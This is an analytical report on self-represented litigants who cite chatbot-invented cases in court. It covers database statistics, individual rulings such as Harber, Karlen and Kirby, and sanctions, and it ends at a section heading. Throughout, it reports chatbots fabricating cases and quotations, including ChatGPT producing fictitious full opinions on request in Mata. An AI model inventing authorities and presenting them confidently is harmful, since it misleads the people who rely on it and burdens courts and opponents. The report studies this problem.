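A share of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many litigants have no lawyer. In 2025, 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases had a self-represented party, according to a docket study described in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) gives almost the same figure, 16.94%, for self-represented plaintiffs since generative AI became widespread.

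Suppose there are 1,000 federal cases and 100 database entries. The 168 cases with a self-represented party account for 60 entries, or 0.36 per case. The other 832 account for 40, or 0.048 per case. By this calculation, a case with a self-represented party is about 7.4 times as likely to appear in the database as one in which everyone has a lawyer.

The answer depends heavily on which self-represented share is used for comparison. The 16.8% leaves out prisoners, who nearly always represent themselves. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) puts the average self-represented share between 2010 and 2025 at 90.1% for prisoner petitions and 14.4% for other federal civil cases. People without lawyers, including prisoners, file about a third of new federal civil suits and appeals, according to the ABA Journal.

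| Self-represented share of the cases for comparison | How many times as likely to appear |
|---|---|
| 16.8% (federal civil cases without prisoners) | 7.4 |
| One third (all new federal civil suits and appeals) | 3.0 |
| 50% (invented mix of federal and state cases) | 1.5 |
| 60% (invented mix of federal and state cases) | 1.0 |

The figure that excludes prisoners is probably fairer, because few prisoners can use a chatbot. State courts are a bigger problem for the comparison, because about 340 of the 1,058 US cases in June came from them and self-representation is normal there. If half of the filers in comparable cases have no lawyer, most of the difference disappears.

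A small count from New York suggests the same. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that state judges dealt with false citations or similar errors in at least 13 cases in a year, only six of which involved self-represented litigants. Thirteen cases are too few to establish anything, but they show no sign of a sevenfold difference.

Counting sides instead of cases changes the result in the other direction. A self-represented litigant usually faces an opponent with a lawyer, and most other cases have lawyers on both sides. If every case has two sides, the 1,000 federal cases have 168 self-represented sides and 1,832 represented ones. A self-represented side is therefore about 16 times as likely as a represented one to appear in the database.

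Other distortions are harder to put a number on:

- A litigant who files ten motions has more chances to cite a false case than one who files two, and self-represented cases now generate far more filings than they did before chatbots.
- One person can account for several entries. Charlotin marks repeat rulings in the same case with a "(2)", as in *Button v. Jimison*, and Pfefferkorn found a family lawyer with four cases in 30 days.
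- Self-represented litigants may face closer scrutiny. Their opponents often have lawyers with Westlaw subscriptions, and law clerks sometimes screen their filings.

The last of these could also have the opposite effect, since a judge who expects little from a self-represented brief might ignore its citations and dismiss the case on other grounds.

Self-represented litigants are probably over-represented among the known federal cases, but the sevenfold estimate is unreliable. Even an accurate ratio would not show that they check less carefully than lawyers do, because they may use general chatbots for more of their drafting. If they used chatbots seven times as often as lawyers, they could check just as carefully and still appear seven times as often.

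### From a chatbot's draft to a published ruling

The number of known cases is the product of four quantities:

*rulings = AI-assisted filings × share with a false authority × share that somebody notices × share that a judge writes up*

KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, that people filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. These signs don't prove that AI was used, and a complaint written with AI may not cite any cases.

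The share of filings with a false authority depends on the chatbot's error rate and on how often users check the citations and remove the invented ones before filing. Researchers studying trust would mainly like to know how often users do this.

Almost nothing is known about how many false authorities are noticed. Opposing lawyers catch many and judges catch some, but Bloomberg Law reports that two US judges published faulty rulings after missing AI errors. False authorities are probably most likely to go unnoticed when neither side has a lawyer. In many family cases, only the judge has the training or the legal database subscription needed to check a citation.

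Even when a judge notices a fabricated citation, there may be no ruling that mentions it. The judge can raise the matter at a hearing, ignore the citation, or decide the case on another point. The litigant may withdraw the filing, or the parties may settle. Macintosh Zheng calls the missing cases the "detection gap" and treats his own count as a minimum. UNC Law Library makes the same point about Westlaw and Lexis, which show only the people who were caught and whose judge reported it.

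It is therefore a mistake to treat the number of known cases divided by the number of lawsuits as an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes a similar calculation. It compares about 955 known US cases with roughly 40 million US cases since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. The arithmetic is right, but many of those 40 million must be debt cases in which the defendant never filed anything, and the 955 exclude cases that nobody noticed or wrote up.

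The count alone says little about how careful users are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people in each of two countries make 100,000 drafts with chatbots, and half contain a false authority. Careful users in one country leave the error in 4% of the bad drafts, while careless users in the other leave it in 40%.

| All numbers invented | Careful users | Careless users |
|---|---|---|
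| AI-assisted drafts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with a false authority (50%) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Filed with the error still in | 2,000 (4%) | 20,000 (40%) |
| Somebody notices | 1,000 (50%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| A judge writes it up | 500 (50%) | 500 (25%) |

Two hypothetical countries could each have 500 known cases even if chatbot users in one were careless and filed ten times as many false authorities as users in the other. The counts would match if courts in the country with careful users checked and reported more. Nobody knows the real rates of checking and reporting well enough to rule out either scenario.

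The same model applies to changes over time. If a better chatbot halves the number of bad drafts, the count falls from 500 to 250 in both countries, even if every user behaves as before. If Charlotin is right that better AI models explain the decline in 2026, the decline is not evidence that people have become more careful. Their trust in chatbots could still be better calibrated than before, because the chatbots' accuracy has moved closer to it.

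A researcher could avoid this problem by taking a random sample of AI-assisted briefs by self-represented litigants from court dockets, looking up every citation, and reading the cited passages. The count would then not depend on judges noticing errors. The sample wouldn't have to be large, since about four of 200 briefs would contain a false authority if they came from the careful users in the example, and about 40 if they came from the careless ones.

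## Individual rulings: what litigants said about why they relied on a chatbot

A database entry shows that a litigant relied on a false citation, but rarely why. Some rulings include the reason, because a US judge who suspects an invented case often orders the litigant to "show cause", meaning to explain in writing or at a hearing why the court should not impose a sanction. These answers are the most direct evidence in the court record of what a chatbot user was thinking.

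This section draws on fourteen cases from 2023 to 2026 in which the ruling, or a published account of it, records something the litigant said about where the false citations came from. Ten are from the United States, two from Britain, and one each from Canada and Israel. They aren't a random sample, and well-known cases are over-represented. For ten of the fourteen, the litigant's explanation comes from a summary by a law firm, a journalist or Charlotin, which may omit part of what the litigant said.

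### Citations from a friend and from a consultant

Felicity Harber was appealing against a £3,265 penalty for failing to tell the British tax authority, HMRC, that she owed £16,326 in capital gains tax. According to the Law Gazette, she argued that she had a reasonable excuse because of her mental health and because it was reasonable for her not to know the law. She cited nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won with excuses like these. Simmons & Simmons' *Inappropriate use of ChatGPT exposed in tax case* reports that four were about ignorance of the law and five about mental health, and that HMRC's lawyer found that none was genuine.

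Under cross-examination, Harber said she had got the cases from "a friend in a solicitor's office" whom she had asked for help. She had no full texts or reference numbers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Using an AI for legal research harbours risk of hallucinations* (2024), she accepted that AI might have generated the cases and could not otherwise explain why no database contained them. The tribunal concluded that they came from ChatGPT or something similar, but believed Harber had not known they were false. She lost the appeal for other reasons.

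Jonathan Karlen gave a similar explanation in Missouri. He was appealing against a judgment of about $311,000 for unpaid wages, damages and the other side's legal fees. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that 22 of the 24 cases in his brief were fictitious and that the other two did not support his argument. News From The States reports that his opponent's lawyers had already noticed the problem. Karlen apologised in his next brief. He said he had hired an online "consultant" who claimed to be a California lawyer, for less than 1% of what a lawyer would have cost, and had not known that the consultant would use AI.

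The court acknowledged his remorse but dismissed the appeal, which had many other defects, and ordered him to pay damages to his opponent. It did not say whether it believed his account of the consultant, and did not need to, because he had submitted the brief in his own name.

If Harber and Karlen were telling the truth, their mistake was to trust another person, so we can learn little from their cases about how far they trusted AI. The cases would still show that AI text can reach litigants who never chose to use it and never saw the warnings that chatbots display. Harber had a fairly good reason to trust her source, since people who work in solicitors' offices usually know where to find cases. Karlen had more reason for doubt. The price was suspiciously low, and the list itself might have alerted him, because two of the cases were called *Smith v. ABC Corporation* and *Jones v. XYZ Company*,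 the kind of names that teachers give to imaginary companies.

Blaming a friend or a consultant is also convenient for a litigant who used ChatGPT and would rather not admit it, and the claim is hard to disprove.

### Users who admitted it

Alim Al-Hamim, a Colorado tenant, sued his landlords over a carpet that smelled of cat urine. He lost and appealed with a brief that mixed real citations with eight invented cases. The landlords' lawyers didn't mention the invented cases. According to *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* (Lipinsky, 2024), the appeal judges could not find them and ordered Al-Hamim to supply copies or explain why he should not be sanctioned. He replied that he had used AI to help prepare the brief, that the citations were false, and that he had "failed to inspect the brief".

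The court imposed no sanction. Al-Hamim had apologised, the judges knew of no earlier false citations by him, and no Colorado appeals court had yet ruled on the problem. But the judges refused to let him file a corrected brief, and he lost the appeal.

The judges didn't decide whether Al-Hamim knew that chatbots invent cases. Lipinsky pointed out that Al-Hamim filed the brief in June 2024, more than a year after newspapers across the country had covered the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. By then, he wrote, the risk was not "arcana known only to members of the bar and judges". The news coverage is a fair reason to hold people responsible, but weak evidence of what one tenant knew. Many people don't read news about lawyers, and those who did might have assumed that the problem had been fixed.

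Jean Laprade, 74, was trying to stop a Quebec court from enforcing a Paris arbitration award of about C$2.6 million in a dispute over an aircraft. A national law firm had represented him until shortly before the hearing. He then wrote his own papers using online resources and AI tools, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade*. The other side's lawyers gave the judge a chart of eight references to non-existent decisions, invented quotations and conclusions that did not match the source.

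Laprade did not deny that AI had made up some of his citations. He said that he was not a lawyer, had done his best in difficult circumstances, and had sincerely believed AI would help him present a full defence. The judge considered whether Laprade had merely wasted everyone's time or had "knowingly attempted to mislead the court" (quoted by Lowrie, 2025, for The Canadian Press). He didn't need to choose, because even the more generous reading justified a penalty, which he set at C$5,000.

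Laprade's explanation comes closer than most to describing misplaced trust. But a person can sincerely believe that AI will help while doubting that each citation is real. Some readers will also discount his sincerity because the Paris tribunal had found that he exploited a drafting error in bad faith. However, the Quebec judge saw him in person and noted his respectful manner.

Benjamin Kirby's case is rarer because the record shows what happened when a litigant had to check his citations. Kirby was asking a Kansas bankruptcy court to cancel his student loans. One of his motions quoted a decision called *In re Sheaffer* as holding that the Education Department "must suspend collection and default-related communications" when a borrower goes to court. On 30 December 2025, the judge ordered him to bring copies of the cases he had cited and show where the quotations appeared.

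Nine days later, Kirby brought a real decision called *Diaz* and two called *Behr*, though the *Behr* citations differed from those in his motion. He could not find any of the quotations he had attributed to them, and he had no copy of *Sheaffer*, which does not seem to exist. In *Kirby v. Nelnet, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas wrote that he acknowledged the mistakes and that the judge saw no sign he had meant to deceive anyone. The judge struck out part of the motion but let him argue from the real cases.

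The ruling doesn't explain why Kirby hadn't checked his citations earlier. He obtained three opinions within nine days, over the New Year holiday, once a judge told him to, though the ruling doesn't say where he found them or how much work it took. It seems that he could have checked at least some of his citations before filing, and that the order made checking more worthwhile to him.

### Users who denied it

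Solomon Jones, who was suing local authorities in Illinois over a series of arrests and tickets, filed an appeal brief attributing quotations to two real cases that did not contain them. When the judges asked for an explanation, he said that he had not used AI and that "[m]isattributed quotations and incorrect citations happen all of the time".

In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, Scudder (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in Chicago that the judges did not believe Jones, because his brief had professional formatting, prose and citations of a kind that self-represented litigants rarely produce, and it attributed invented quotations to real cases on the right subject. But Scudder conceded that Jones had a point, since the court often sees inaccurate statements of law from people without lawyers and usually moves past them. The judges imposed no sanction because they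 had no reason to think the errors were deliberate, or that Jones had the training or resources to check a citation.

Scudder's second assumption is questionable. Jones did not say he lacked resources, according to the ruling's summary of his reply. Both cases were real, so free websites may well have had them, and searching an opinion for a quotation takes no legal training. The Missouri court took almost the opposite view in Karlen's case, noting that other self-represented appellants had won appeals there using free case law.

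In Britain, a former solicitor named Bandla also denied using AI. He was appealing against a decision of the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and his papers cited at least 27 cases the regulator could not find. According to Charlotin's summary, he said he had searched Google for "supportive" case law and had not checked the results against official sources. Under questioning in court, he admitted he had never read the judgments. He did not withdraw the citations after learning they were fictitious. The High Court found his explanations inconsistent and threw out the appeal as an abuse of process.

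Bandla may have used Google, as he said, and still have copied AI text, because search pages now often put an AI-written summary above the links. His admission that he never read the cases is more informative than his denial. It harmed his position, so he had little reason to invent it, and he had the training to know why it mattered. Of the fourteen explanations, his is the clearest sign of indifference to whether the citations were true.

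### Sorting the explanations

The other seven explanations are much shorter. Three litigants simply admitted using AI: Zherka in Massachusetts, who had used it for several filings; Boatner in Missouri; and a bankrupt debtor. internetcases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm* recounts that the debtor admitted it when the judge asked at a hearing how he had found his cases. One of his three problem citations led to a decision that a court had since vacated, one led to a case that was nothing like his description of it, and one led to no case at all.

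| Explanation | Who gave it | What it suggests, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Believed AI would help | Laprade | Misplaced trust |
| Innocent mistake | Newbern | Misplaced trust, perhaps |
| Used AI and did not inspect the text | Al-Hamim | Misplaced trust or indifference |
| Used AI, with no reason on record | Kirby, Zherka, Boatner, the debtor | Nothing definite |
| Said in advance that there might be errors | Ehrlich | Limited trust, and checking left to the court |
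| Combined AI with public tools and summaries | Raven's representative | Misplaced trust in several weak sources |
| Had no specialised legal resources | A New York litigant | Costly verification |
| Got the text from someone else | Harber, Karlen | Misplaced trust in a person |
| Denied using AI | Jones, Bandla | Nothing about trust in chatbots; indifference in Bandla's case |

None of the fourteen litigants in the table is on record as saying plainly that they did not know a chatbot could invent a case, though this is probably the explanation people most expect. Some may have said so without the judge or a summary repeating it. Often the judge is the one who suggests that the litigant did not know.

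Liu and colleagues write that self-represented litigants are often unaware that AI can fabricate cases, citing two rulings, *Al-Hamim* and *Ligeri v. Amazon*. But in his reply, as the court describes it, Al-Hamim did not claim to be unaware of this. Judge Lipinsky writes only that a self-represented litigant may not understand the risk, and that Al-Hamim would be responsible even if he hadn't known. The official summary attached to the opinion describes him as unfamiliar with AI's limitations, but it carries a warning not to rely on it as the court's own language.

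In *Ligeri v. Amazon* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington recorded no explanation from Ligeri, who had cited a non-existent case and invented a quotation from a Supreme Court decision in lawsuits over his closed seller account. Amazon suggested that he was using AI, and the judge remarked that he was "possibly unaware" that such software makes up citations. Liu and colleagues may well be right that many litigants don't know this, but the judges in the two rulings were making a charitable guess.

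The New York litigant is the only one of the fourteen on record as blaming a lack of access. According to Bloomberg Law, he said he had no specialised legal resources because he was representing himself. That makes it harder to confirm an obscure citation, but it is a less convincing reason for not looking at all, since a free search would at least have raised a doubt about a case that doesn't exist.

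Ehrlich gave his explanation before anyone had caught him. He was asking an Israeli court to order the country's academy of sciences to let him speak at a conference on the uses and dangers of AI in research. According to Charlotin's summary, he disclosed in his request that he had used AI and asked the court to treat any "technical" error as a good-faith mistake. He then cited many judgments that did not exist. The court replied that precedents are not a technical matter and that anyone who cites them must check them, with or without a lawyer.

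Ehrlich evidently knew that the text might contain errors. He may have expected wrong dates or page numbers rather than invented judgments, in which case he still trusted the chatbot too much. But he responded to his doubt mainly by adding a one-sentence disclaimer, when checking the text would have taken hours. He relied on the chatbot without fully trusting it, and left the judge to do the checking.

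None of these litigants is on record as having checked the citations with a chatbot. The best-known example involves the lawyers in *Mata*, who went back to ChatGPT after the judge ordered them to produce the full decisions. Ross Martin's *ChatGPT fluffs legal arguments* describes how they asked, "Can you show me the whole opinion?" and filed the longer fictitious texts it generated as copies of the cases. Raven Investigations, a company disputing a US government contract, came a little closer to checking this way than the other litigants. According to Charlotin, its representative, who was not a lawyer, had combined AI platforms with other public tools and secondary summaries. But if one source copied from another, their agreement is no more reliable than the worst of them, and the agency's own published decisions would have shown whether the citations were real.

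### How much an excuse is worth

Litigants give nearly all of these explanations after someone has found the error, to a judge who is deciding whether to punish them. An apology seems to help. *In re James Lawrence Bryant, Jr. and Sharon Renea Bryant* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, concerns a married couple who filed eight documents in three weeks in their bankruptcy case, several of them with false or misleading citations. After the judge ordered them to explain, they withdrew some of the documents and showed contrition, and the court imposed no sanction. The ruling's summary does not include their reasons.

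A person who had taken a deliberate chance would have the same motive to apologise and plead ignorance. Suppose that half the litigants who file invented cases had no idea that chatbots make them up, and that the other half knew and took the risk. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second tell the judge they didn't know, then hearing this raises the probability that a litigant really didn't know from 50% to only 60%:

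0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If only 10% of the second group said it, the probability would be 90%. These numbers are invented, but an excuse is good evidence only if people for whom it is false seldom use it. A claim of ignorance is hard to disprove, so many people would probably make it falsely. But a judge can test a claim about how someone prepared a filing by asking for copies of the cases, as in Kirby's hearing.

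Litigants' actions before they were caught can be more informative than their later explanations. Oscar Brownfield accused his employer's lawyers of knowingly filing false claims and asked an Oklahoma federal court to sanction them. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that his own motion, written with AI, cited fictitious cases. This suggests he didn't suspect the citations were false, since his accusation invited a comparison with his own filing.

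The same reasoning applies to *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, an Israeli case from May 2025. Charlotin writes that the plaintiffs sent a judge what looked like a direct quotation from one of her own judgments, but she had never written it, and the judgment did not deal with the question. She was the person most likely to notice that the quotation was false. In Michigan, Heidi Lepp openly filed a "Legal Analysis Report" produced with ChatGPT, according to Charlotin, and the court refused to consider it because it contained fictitious citations. The litigants in all three cases acted as if they believed the output. This isn't proof that they did, since a reckless litigant might act the same way, but anyone who doubted a citation would have had good reason not to do these things.

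The invented authorities may help to explain the belief. Harber's nine cases matched her two excuses, and Kirby's quotation was exactly what he needed a court to have said. A lay person who already feels wronged probably takes such a close fit as confirmation, while a judge who knows how rarely a precedent fits perfectly takes it as a warning sign. In *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, a Mississippi judge became suspicious because the plaintiff's invented cases were unusually on point compared with her other citations. The plaintiff suggested that they were innocent mistakes, but the judge rejected this, partly because of how she had conducted the rest of the case, and dismissed her federal claims against a police officer in part as a sanction.

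In a subtler example, the Bryants wanted the court to set aside a confession of judgment, a document in which a debtor accepts in advance that a creditor may have a judgment against him. They cited *Pulley v. Pulley* under the wrong volume and page. *In re Bryant* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2025) explains that *Pulley* is a real case and does state a rule they relied on, about what such a document must contain. But the court in *Pulley* held that the debtor could not challenge his own confession of judgment. Looking up the case name would have reassured the Bryants, even though the decision mostly went against debtors in their position.

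### Lawyers give the same excuses

A lack of legal training and databases can't be the only reason self-represented litigants file invented cases, because lawyers file them too. By February 2026, Charlotin had found 239 US cases involving lawyers, a figure the Fifth Circuit quoted.

Ignorance about chatbots is harder to rule out, because lawyers can share it. The clearest statement of misplaced trust in any of these rulings comes from a lawyer who represented a debtor in *In re Martin*, a 2025 bankruptcy case in Illinois. According to Duane Morris, he told the judge that he had not verified the AI's results because he assumed it would not fabricate quotes. He knew what a citation was for and how to check one, but he misunderstood how the tool behaves.

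Other lawyers knew to check but say they lacked the time. Liu and colleagues cite three examples from 2025 and 2026. Still others say, as Harber and Karlen did, that someone else wrote the text. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah appeal, an unlicensed law clerk had obtained an invented case from ChatGPT, and the lawyers said they had not known anyone had used AI. In *Ramirez v. Humala*, in New York, four of the eight cases a paralegal found were invented, and the lawyer filed them without looking them up.

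The overlap suggests that lawyers and self-represented litigants fail to check citations largely for the same reasons. A chatbot's draft looks finished, most of its citations are usually real, and checking them is tedious and seems unnecessary until one turns out to be false. These problems are worse for a lay person. A tenant who must answer an eviction suit by Friday has less time than most lawyers, and she doesn't know what a holding is or that she should check the draft against it.

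The comparison is limited because lawyers also explain themselves under threat, and they have more to lose. Saying they were too busy is embarrassing, but admitting they knew a citation might be false could end their career. Counts of rulings also can't show which group trusts chatbots more.

### Doing it again after a warning

A litigant who files invented cases after a judge has warned them can no longer claim ignorance of the risk. For example, a tribunal in Queensland, Australia, told Carly Wise, who was representing herself, to check the authorities she relied on. According to Charlotin, she then cited four invented cases in an application to have a tribunal member removed for bias.

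An Arizona federal court denied a motion in *Polite v. TitleMax* partly because the motion cited invented cases, and the court noted the problem when it denied another motion in January 2026. In *Obi v. Cook County* (2026), a judge in Chicago would normally have overlooked a self-represented plaintiff's breach of the page limit, but refused because of the plaintiff's "egregious, repeated, and ongoing" violations. These included a motion in which the other side had identified 13 invented cases, quotations and statements of law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the judge as adding that it was not the first time.

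These three rulings don't seem to record why the litigants did it again, and several reasons are possible:

- They may have blamed one bad answer, or one bad chatbot, and gone on trusting the next. A person who corrects a single citation but not their opinion of the tool is still badly calibrated.
- They may have tried to check in a way that doesn't work, for example by asking the chatbot whether its cases were real.
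- They may have known the risk and decided that a late or missing filing would be worse.
- They may not have cared, or may have thought the judge was biased and the warning was part of the bias. Wise was, after all, accusing a tribunal member of bias.

Only the first two reasons involve misplaced trust. The third may be a reasonable decision for someone with poor options, although other people bear part of the burden. A warning that explains how to look up a case might help with the first two but would do little about the others.

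It is hard to say how often litigants repeat the mistake. In the early-2026 copy of Charlotin's table, three of the 30 self-represented entries are marked "(2)" for a repeat ruling, and *Polite* makes a fourth. That would be about 13%, but a second ruling can concern the same filing as the first. The table also can't show who learned from a warning, because a litigant who starts checking citations produces no new entry. Many have no chance to repeat the mistake because the ruling that contains the warning also ends the case, as Al-Hamim's did.

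Public warnings from courts don't seem to reach other litigants well. In February 2024, the Missouri court used Karlen's case to urge everyone who appeared before it, with or without a lawyer, to take note. Boatner later appealed in the same state with a brief that cited six cases, four of them fictitious, and the judges pointed to the earlier decision, Legal Newsline reports. In Britain, people who represent themselves don't usually read tax tribunal decisions before appealing against a tax bill. A former restaurant owner named Omar Rafique cited invented cases before the same tribunal that had ruled on Harber's case, according to City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC*.

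### What the chats would show

Most of this uncertainty exists because the judges in these cases saw the filing and heard the explanation but rarely saw the prompts, the chatbot's replies or any warnings in them. *Mata* is especially useful partly because one of the lawyers' questions to ChatGPT became public. Lepp's report is another exception, but it was a finished product, and Charlotin's entry doesn't mention the prompts that led to it.

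Three litigants could file the same invented case after very different conversations with a chatbot. One might ask for a brief and copy the answer, perhaps without ever thinking about accuracy. Another might doubt the cases, ask the chatbot whether they were real, and accept its confident yes. A third might see a warning that the citations needed checking and delete it before filing. All three could then tell a judge, more or less truthfully, that they had made an innocent mistake.

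Judges have little reason to ask why a litigant relied on a chatbot, because they can usually decide whether the litigant made a reasonable inquiry without knowing what the litigant believed. Scudder, for example, wrote that the court did not need to settle whether Jones had used AI. Kirby's judge did order him to identify any AI tool and output he used, but only in future filings.

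## How courts respond: warnings, sanctions, disclosure rules and guidance

A self-represented litigant who cites an invented case will most likely get a warning. Fines are less common, and judges rarely seem to end a case over a false citation alone. Courts usually punish lawyers more severely for the same error. Many courts have written rules to keep false citations out of filings, but nobody seems to have tested whether the penalties or the rules work.

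### From no response to a ban on filing

The mildest response is to take no action. Charlotin lists three cases invented by a self-represented litigant in *Nikolic v Nationwide News*, decided by the Supreme Court of Victoria in May 2025, and records no consequence. The true number of such outcomes must be far higher, since most fabricated citations that judges ignore never appear in a ruling.

The warning in *Luther v. Oklahoma DHS*, from May 2025, is typical. The federal judge told the plaintiff that she was free to use AI, but that citing more non-existent cases "will result in sanctions up to and including dismissal". A day earlier, a Massachusetts court had gone further with Zherka, who admitted using AI for several filings. The court struck a motion from the record but allowed a new version.

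Courts also order self-represented litigants to pay money. Bloomberg Law reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge in Oklahoma fined Oscar Brownfield $500 for the fictitious cases in his motion against his employer's lawyers. The lawyers had asked for $7,000. As of March 2026, the largest amount in Charlotin's database for a self-represented litigant was more than $66,000. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes that case, in which a man was suing over the rights to internet addresses such as "a.com". The $66,000 was for the other side's legal fees, and it covered duplicate motions and other bad-faith conduct as well as the fake citations.

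In October 2025, the Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed a self-represented man's appeal in *Chastain v. City of Kansas City* because his brief broke the state's briefing rules and pointed to no actual law. The brief cited "AI overviews" from internet searches instead of cases, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rulings and rules on AI. The AI text was only part of the problem.

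The harshest response is to restrict what a person may file in future. TechSpot reports that after a litigant named Sauve filed AI-assisted papers in Minnesota, the state's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, ordered that any more would be "shredded without any additional notice". The article presents Sauve's filings as an example of weak claims in professional-looking documents and doesn't mention invented cases.

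Severe penalties are therefore weak evidence of how judges view a false citation by itself. Charlotin told Strom that a false citation is often "only one factor amongst many", and that many self-represented litigants who are sanctioned are vexatious, meaning they sue repeatedly without good grounds.

### How often each side pays

Charlotin's table gives an outcome for most rulings. The counts below group each ruling by its main consequence and cover 28 consecutive entries about litigants and lawyers, dated 14 May to 1 June 2025.

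| Main consequence | Self-represented litigants (15) | Lawyers (13) |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded, or the argument simply failed | 3 | 2 |
| Warning or reminder | 9 | 2 |
| Paper struck or sent back for refiling | 1 | 1 |
| Fine, costs or legal fees | 2 | 7 |
| Referral to a professional body, without a fine | 0 | 1 |

Both fines on self-represented litigants came from Israel and were for 250 and 500 shekels (roughly $70 and $140). No self-represented person in these entries lost a whole case over false citations, although one Israeli lawyer's class action ended partly for that reason. The sample is small and more than a year old, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but the difference between the groups is large.

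Larger US counts also show a gap between self-represented litigants and lawyers. By March 2026, at least 24 self-represented litigants had received monetary sanctions, according to Strom. The database listed about 160 US entries for self-represented litigants in October 2025 and about 635 in June 2026, so those 24 were between 4% and 15% of the total in March. Of the 587 US entries for lawyers in October 2026, 158 (27%) had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000, according to Vaquill. Professional sanctions appeared in 116 entries, probably including some of the same ones, and have no equivalent for people without a licence to practise law.

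More than half of the 24 fines came after the start of December 2025, but the number of rulings was also growing fast. Strom counts 52 in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. The chance that a particular litigant would be fined may not have changed, so the recent fines do not necessarily show that judges are losing patience.

### One standard or two

Many judges say that everyone has the same duty to cite real law. Soliman (2026), in *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, quotes a Brooklyn court as saying that a self-represented litigant "acquires no greater rights than any other litigant". In another Brooklyn case, the court and the plaintiff's lawyer had to spend time checking a self-represented defendant's AI-written motions, and the court held that the rules on AI applied to both sides.

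The best argument for holding self-represented litigants to the same standard as lawyers is that the harm doesn't depend on who wrote the brief, since the opponent has to pay someone to search for the non-existent case either way. Excusing people who didn't know that chatbots invent cases would also give them a reason not to find out.

Supporters of heavier penalties add that lighter ones have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana, which wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But that case, *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, was about a lawyer, who had a licence and a reputation to protect. The initial recommendation was a $15,000 penalty, but Charlotin notes that the court imposed $6,000 and stressed that this was sufficient.

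Those who favour a more lenient standard for lay people base their case on what a litigant could have known and checked. Liu and colleagues argue that courts designed their responses with lawyers in mind, and say that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. They expect that if penalties keep rising and checking remains difficult, some self-represented litigants will stop using AI, while people who can pay for proper research will keep using it.

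Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the treatment of Jonathan Karlen, whose consultant had supplied 22 fictitious cases. The Missouri court cited professional rules that bind only lawyers and ordered him to pay $10,000. The penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* was $5,000, even though the lawyers there had misled the judge. The comparison is a little unfair to the Missouri court, because Karlen's $10,000 went towards his opponent's legal fees. Those fees were the same however much Karlen knew, though his knowledge does matter to whether he deserved punishment.

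The strength of the argument about access also depends on the country and the type of error. A Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", and Liu and colleagues accept that American courts can't assume checking is that easy. Still, lack of access excuses a wrong page number, or a citation to a case that a later court overturned, better than it excuses an invented case, because a free search would at least raise doubts about whether the case exists.

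Many judges use one standard to decide whether a litigant broke the rule and another to set the penalty. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a Colorado ruling from November 2025, the magistrate judge applied an objective standard and found that the self-represented plaintiffs had not acted reasonably, according to the blog *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025). In *Bauche v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court chose not to sanction a taxpayer who had cited non-existent cases, noting that he had no lawyer, but warned that it might do so next time. So judges disagree more about how severely to penalize a lay person than about whether that person did anything wrong.

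### Knowledge, candour, repetition and money

A litigant who ignores a warning risks a fine. On 29 August 2025, a federal court in Michigan noticed error-filled citations in a filing by Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant, and told him to check his citations in future. In November, the court raised the same problem in another of his filings. In December, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou ordered him to pay $2,900 for what she called a "pattern of submitting misleading filings" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant*, 2025).

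Judges do not always follow a warning with a sanction. In *Andersen v. Olympus as Daybreak*, a court in Utah had already warned a self-represented plaintiff about legal misrepresentations. When fabricated citations appeared again, the court issued another warning, according to Charlotin's table.

Candour helps lawyers considerably. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Self-represented litigants who admit the error also tend to do well, as Zherka and Al-Hamim did. But an apology stops helping if the litigant repeats the error. The man who wanted "a.com" apologised for AI-generated errors and then, according to the judge, kept filing fake citations.

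It is harder to tell how much weight judges give to a litigant's ability to pay. The Oklahoma fine was one-fourteenth of what the other side wanted, but Bloomberg Law doesn't say whether Brownfield's finances were the reason. Court filings show that before the fine, he had paid $1,800, more than three times the fine, for a certificate course on hallucination and ethical AI. He asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that precedent entitles people without lawyers to more leniency, but the judge refused.

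Courts should consider ability to pay when setting a fine, because an amount that a law firm would barely notice can ruin a tenant. If a litigant has no money, a judge who wants to do more than warn has to strike the filing or dismiss the case. A poor person could then lose a home or a discrimination claim for conduct that would bring a lawyer a $3,000 fine.

### Disclosure, certificates and bans

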